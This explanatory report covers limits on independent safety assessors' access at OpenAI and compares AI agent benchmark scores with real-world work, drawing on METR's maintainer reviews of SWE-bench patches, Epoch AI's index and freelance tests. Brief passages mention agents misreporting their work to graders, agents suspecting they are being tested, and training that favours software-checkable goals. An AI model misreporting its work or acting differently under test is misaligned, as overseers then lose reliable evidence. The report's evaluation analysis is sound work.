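Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings. These protections are useful, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps the public from seeing the evidence that is hardest for outsiders to get elsewhere.

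Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seem able to talk to employees and that none can read its internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. By 4 December, Apollo Research was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, perhaps too far for a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If the pilot finds no misconduct,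 how reassuring that is will depend on how much Apollo Research could examine.

Developers can also delay bad news. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but a fixed deadline would stop a company from using repairs to postpone an embarrassing report.

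### What a trustworthy report states

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible, so that readers can judge an evaluation's limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. *Open-World Evaluations* asks for much the same and adds that evaluators should hold a dry run and watch the agent as it works, because reading the logs afterwards comes too late to stop an unwanted email. For a live test, a report should give:

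- the ability or conduct under test, and what would have counted as failure
- the exact model, harness, instructions and budget, with the date of every change
- the number of runs, including any that the evaluator abandoned
- who the customers were and whether they knew about the test
- each time a person helped, why, and for how long
- all costs, including model usage, rent, wages and preparation
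- any signs that the agent suspected a test
- who paid, who chose the model, and who could delay or remove findings
- where to read the logs, and what is missing from them

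## Do benchmark scores predict real-world results?

Benchmarks avoid many of the problems of live tests, but a repeatable score helps an employer only if the models that score well also do good work. Comparing benchmark scores with results from an agent-run shop can't show whether they do, because the job, the people and the scoring all differ. METR twice avoided this problem by scoring the same work in two ways.

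### The same code, scored twice

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had already completed these tasks, taking 20 minutes to four hours on each. The agent's code changes passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of 19 points either way. METR's staff also reviewed one of the agent's attempts at each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be added to the project without substantial extra work.

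Four of those patches had passed the tests. One still got the core function wrong, and all four lacked adequate tests for the new code. Most also had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each patch, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed to do a task from scratch.

Four patches are a very small sample. If half of all test-passing patches were mergeable, four chosen at random would still include no mergeable ones about 6 per cent of the time. METR's staff, who don't maintain these projects, judged the patches, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

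METR's next study was much larger and used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source software. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark runs two sets of tests on each patch. The first set should pass only after a correct fix, while the second passed before the patch and should still pass.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of its 500 faults. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI. It attributes the rejections of merged patches to noisy judgement, and so divides the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent whose code the maintainers would merge 34 per cent of the time therefore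 gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

After this adjustment, the agents scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. METR's adjusted and unadjusted gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 per cent of the faults and wrote code the maintainers would merge for about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after adjustment. Because there were only 47 human patches, the true human acceptance rate could be from about 54 to 80 per cent, but the gap would still be between 16 and 29 points.

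The agents had one attempt at each fault, while a human developer usually revises a patch after comments. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR does not conclude that agents cannot write mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

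The newest of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the size of the gap for late-2026 models is unknown.

### One number for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The usual way to build such a scale comes from educational testing. A statistician estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores:

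expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The number a sets how sharply a benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 165 and a is 0.2, a model with an ability of 161 would be expected to score 31 per cent and one with an ability of 169 to score 69 per cent. On an older benchmark with a difficulty of 130, both would score over 99 per cent, so only harder benchmarks could show which is better.

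Points on such a scale measure the distance between models and don't correspond to any amount of finished work. Small differences are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Scores can change after publication, presumably as more benchmark results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on 23 October 2026 Mantell and Stewart listed Astra at 169 and Fable at 166.

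A single overall score also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks.

### How the newest models compare

Standard agent benchmarks have become more like office work. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each of the benchmark's more than 600 tasks sets up a small simulated company with customer records, emails and spreadsheets, then gives the agent a request that a real employee might get. Software grades only the data the agent leaves behind, not its reply, so an agent could pass even if it misreported what it had done.

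For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 11 fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, law and finance, and worked with 14 specialised data suppliers to write 206 tasks.

The table compares results on these benchmarks with results on simulated, real-work and live tests. A dash marks a missing result. The last column contains results from three different models, Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon.

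| Test | Date | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | A Gemini 4 model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | November 2026; October for Gemini | Roughly tied for first | Roughly tied for first | 166 (Argon) |
| AutomationBench, human resources tasks | November or December 2026 | – | 43.3% | 39.2% (Argon) |
| GDPx, overall | November 2026 | Below Astra | First | Below Astra (Neon) |
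| ORGWorld, workdays passed | 2026 | 69.6% | – | 55.4% (Carbon) |
| Vending-Bench 2, final balance | November 2026 | $9,628 | – | $16,484 (Carbon) |
| Remote Labor Index | November 2026 | 41.3% | – | – |
| Epoch AI's work tasks, average rubric score | November 2026 | 82% | 65% | – |
| MMM-Bench, average loss | 30 November to early December 2026 | $203 | $89 | $256 (Neon) |

Scores for Claude's Fable models are harder to interpret because safety filters block some of their answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that an evaluator can then pass the task to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 per cent of tasks. If Opus 4.8 solved half of those, counting them all as failures would lower the score by four points. Zapier leaves Fable 5.1 out of its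 ranking because the model's results, which include a fallback to Opus 5, are not directly comparable.

### Do benchmarks put the models in the right order?

The Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects, ranks them in mostly the same order as the benchmarks do. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 on Epoch AI's index in October, and each succeeded on about 21 per cent of the freelance projects in Anthropic's November figures. Fable 5.2 had about twice their success rate on the projects and tied for first on Epoch AI's index.

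Results from the summer show the same agreement about order, but the size of the lead varies greatly. The index scores in this table come from ProPakistani. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran EnterpriseOps-Gym, in which agents do multi-step tasks in eight business areas and software checks the final state of the databases.

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, June 2026 | 161 | 160 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
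| EnterpriseOps-Gym, July 2026 | 51% | 47% |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | 15.8% | 6.3% |

The models' results are close in the first two rows, but Fable 5 succeeded two and a half times as often on the freelance projects.

Models with close benchmark scores can also differ widely in office work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, but Fable 5.2 led by 17 points when people graded both on Epoch AI's own office tasks. The index includes mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra is strong, but that strength helps little with tasks such as designing a chart. Kan and colleagues also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, although they ranked it first overall. However, Epoch AI's test is small, and its October results show no such gap. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on the office tasks, while the index put Astra three points ahead.

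An agent's results can depend more on the job than on its overall ability. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents prepare tax work from client records and look for issues that the client has missed. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9.2 per cent of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8 per cent, although the two have equal scores on Epoch AI's index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8 per cent.

GPT-6.2 Astra finished ahead of Fable 5.2 in MMM-Bench, the live contest between small online businesses, but behind it on Epoch AI's tasks. This is weak evidence that either test is wrong. The difference between their losses could easily be chance, and Fable 5.2 sold more, which fits the office results.

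The Vending-Bench 2 results are harder to reconcile with benchmark scores. GPT-6 Astra earned 68 per cent more than Opus 5.5, a gap too large to be due to chance, and Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth. The test involves running a simulated shop, which rewards bargaining and a willingness to place large orders. Few benchmarks measure these.

A large benchmark lead is a fairly good sign that a model will do better work, but a small lead is weak evidence. The benefit also depends on the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects most users to see no appreciable difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, except on difficult, complex or long tasks. An employer whose tasks are simple may gain nothing from using the higher-ranked model.

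### Do benchmarks show how fast agents are improving?

Benchmarks and real-work tests both show rapid progress. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizon began growing about 40 per cent faster in 2024. The best results on the Remote Labor Index and Vending-Bench 2 have also risen steeply.

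The pace is much harder to predict. Between June and October 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by eight points, from 161 to 169. The success rate on freelance projects was 15.8 per cent for Fable 5 and about 21 per cent for the two October leaders. Within weeks, Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the October leaders' rate. Differences in harness or grading may explain some of this uneven progress, but nobody could have predicted the November jump from the earlier index scores.

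Code quality and test results can also improve at different times. In METR's study of SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 51 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 wrote 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. Many of them failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests only slightly more often than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality.

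Across all five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year. This estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore weak evidence that useful work improves more slowly in the long run.

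Live results can even move the other way, as the AI Village's second charity fundraiser did when its audience shrank.

### Do benchmarks show how much of the work is usable?

Benchmark scores do not predict real-world results, and the error can be large. METR converted its SWE-bench results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The exact numbers are uncertain because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers it a robust finding that the automatic tests greatly overstate the horizon.

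An employer can't correct for this by applying a standard discount, such as halving every score, because the gap varies too much between projects. The adjusted gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18, 23 and 43 points for three similar Python projects. The right discount for less similar work, such as that of an architect's office, is unknown.

Hong and colleagues give another reason why a benchmark percentage has no fixed meaning. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty to separate today's best models from earlier ones, without comparing the models with human workers. A score of 50 per cent may only mean that the designers picked suitably hard tasks, and a much better model may score 50 per cent on the benchmark's successor a year later.

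Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests in open-source projects check one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. In METR's small check of patches that had failed the tests, maintainers would have accepted the agent's repair for only one fault in 27, so wrongly rejected patches are too rare there to offset the benchmark's overstatement of the models' ability.

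### Why do the results differ?

In METR's two studies, the tests and the reviewers judged the same patches, so the choice of easily checked tasks can't explain why the reviewers were harsher. That choice probably matters more in comparisons between a benchmark and a whole job, because agents do best on clearly defined work. Tasks with automatic checks can still be hard. The best agent in July failed about half of those in EnterpriseOps-Gym.

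The best-supported explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and real-world results in coding is that the benchmarks don't check code quality. Maintainers often rejected working patches because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. They also rejected some patches that broke other code or didn't fix the fault. Better automatic tests could catch many of that second group, but someone still has to read the code to judge whether it is clear enough to maintain.

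Developers' training methods may widen the gap between benchmark scores and real-world results. Hong and colleagues compare some models to high school students whose teachers prepare them for one exam. METR likewise suspects that rewarding models for passing automatic checks favours goals that software can check over goals such as clear documentation. Nobody has tested this directly by training two copies of a model with different rewards and having people grade their work.

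Epoch AI's benchmark SpireClimb offers some evidence against the idea that models score well because they remember the test material. Agents play the strategy game *Slay the Spire* through a screen, and Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its runs at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so models' training data includes a lot about it. At the highest difficulty, Astra won 17 per cent of runs in the original and 35 per cent in the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's top difficulty is easier, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a model that depended on old strategy guides would have struggled with the new game.

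Missing context explains some of agents' failures at work, but supplying it would still leave much of the gap between their benchmark scores and real-world results. A benchmark usually gives the agent all the information it needs, while an employee has to find out what the manager wants. When Xuan gave agents all the requirements at the start, their programs improved, but they completed no more assignments. METR reviewed all 18 tasks in its 2025 study and concluded that none needed private knowledge, yet it could not merge any of the patches it checked.

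People who argue, bluff or change their minds can hurt an agent's results, as they did when they persuaded Claudius to give away its shop's profits. But the gap between benchmark scores and real-world results also appears in METR's studies and on the freelance projects, where nobody tried to manipulate the agent. People can also help an agent, since a maintainer's comments might make many rejected patches acceptable. Agents normally don't receive such comments during benchmarks.

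Employers' acceptance standards are another part of the explanation. In Hong's test, Fable 5.2 earned most of the rubric points but did not meet the employee standard on any task. Surge AI's tax test is similarly strict. An attempt passes only if it earns at least 95 per cent of the rubric points, and no model passed more than 11 per cent of attempts.

The maintainers' strictness does not fully explain the gap, though. METR also applied a looser standard, passing any patch that the maintainer thought was more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 per cent of the human patches met it. After the same kind of adjustment for the human rate, the agents still scored roughly half as well as they did on the automatic tests, so many of their patches were well short of acceptable.

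### Is the gap only a delay?

A defender of benchmarks could reply that high scores do predict real-world success, but some time in advance. Agents first learn to produce something that works, and later learn to add the polish that clients want. The freelance results fit this explanation well. In 2025, agents scored high on many benchmarks but could complete almost none of the projects. A year later, Fable 5.2 completed about two fifths of them.

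Acceptance standards can produce such a jump even if the underlying improvement is smooth. Suppose a client accepts work that meets at least 19 of 20 requirements, and the agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Share of work accepted |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 74% |

On a benchmark that gives partial credit, the score would rise from 80 to 90 per cent while the amount of usable work rose more than fivefold. Hong and colleagues expect this to happen in offices as models become good enough at one task after another, as they already have with Epoch AI's basic charts.

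METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of how far mergeable code lags behind code that passes automatic tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of about 8 minutes by the maintainers' standard. That falls between the horizons measured by automatic tests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 (4 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (31 minutes), so the lag was somewhere between 7 and 15 months. But GPT-5, released a month before Sonnet 4.5, had a horizon of only 2 minutes by the maintainers' standard, so the lag depends heavily on the model.

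If the delay is constant, benchmarks are a useful forecast of what agents will be able to do at work about a year later, but if it is growing, benchmark progress is becoming a worse guide to progress on real work. Five models are too few to tell which is happening. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat METR's study with the models of late 2026.

Poor harnesses are another possible cause. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI programming during 2025 came from harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which METR did not test. METR's 2025 study used a basic harness, and METR acknowledges that agents might do much better work with a better one. For example, a harness could give the agent a checklist that reminds it to write tests and documentation before it submits a patch.

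Even with the Center for AI Safety's elaborate harness, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 8.3 per cent of the freelance projects. A better harness may close part of the gap, but most of it remained with this one. To measure the harness's effect properly, an evaluator would have to run the same model in both a plain and an elaborate harness and have the same people grade all the work.

### What benchmarks do better

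Benchmarks compare models much more precisely than real-world tests do. A score of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks. With 11 pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is about 15 points, so two models of quite different ability could easily get the same score.

Benchmark grading also stays the same as new models appear, whereas a human grader who has seen fifty versions of a floor plan may become stricter or more careless. Artificial Analysis adapted EnterpriseOps-Gym to its own harness so that it could run every model the same way and keep adding new ones.

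Controlled conditions make it easier to measure speed as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents use a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from the models' developer and from simulated delays, but a similar comparison would be hard to make in a real office, where the time would also depend on how quickly colleagues replied.

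Benchmarks can also help a developer find a specific weakness. A low software score points to something the developer's engineers can work on, whereas a $203 loss might come from the website, the advertisements or the time of year. Longer benchmarks may narrow the gap with real work. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that Epoch AI built with METR.

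An employer's cheapest approach is probably to use benchmarks to choose a few agents, then test them on real tasks from its own office. Epoch AI recommends repeating such trials regularly. A company that tested an agent on its floor plans in October 2025 and never again would have missed nearly all the progress since.
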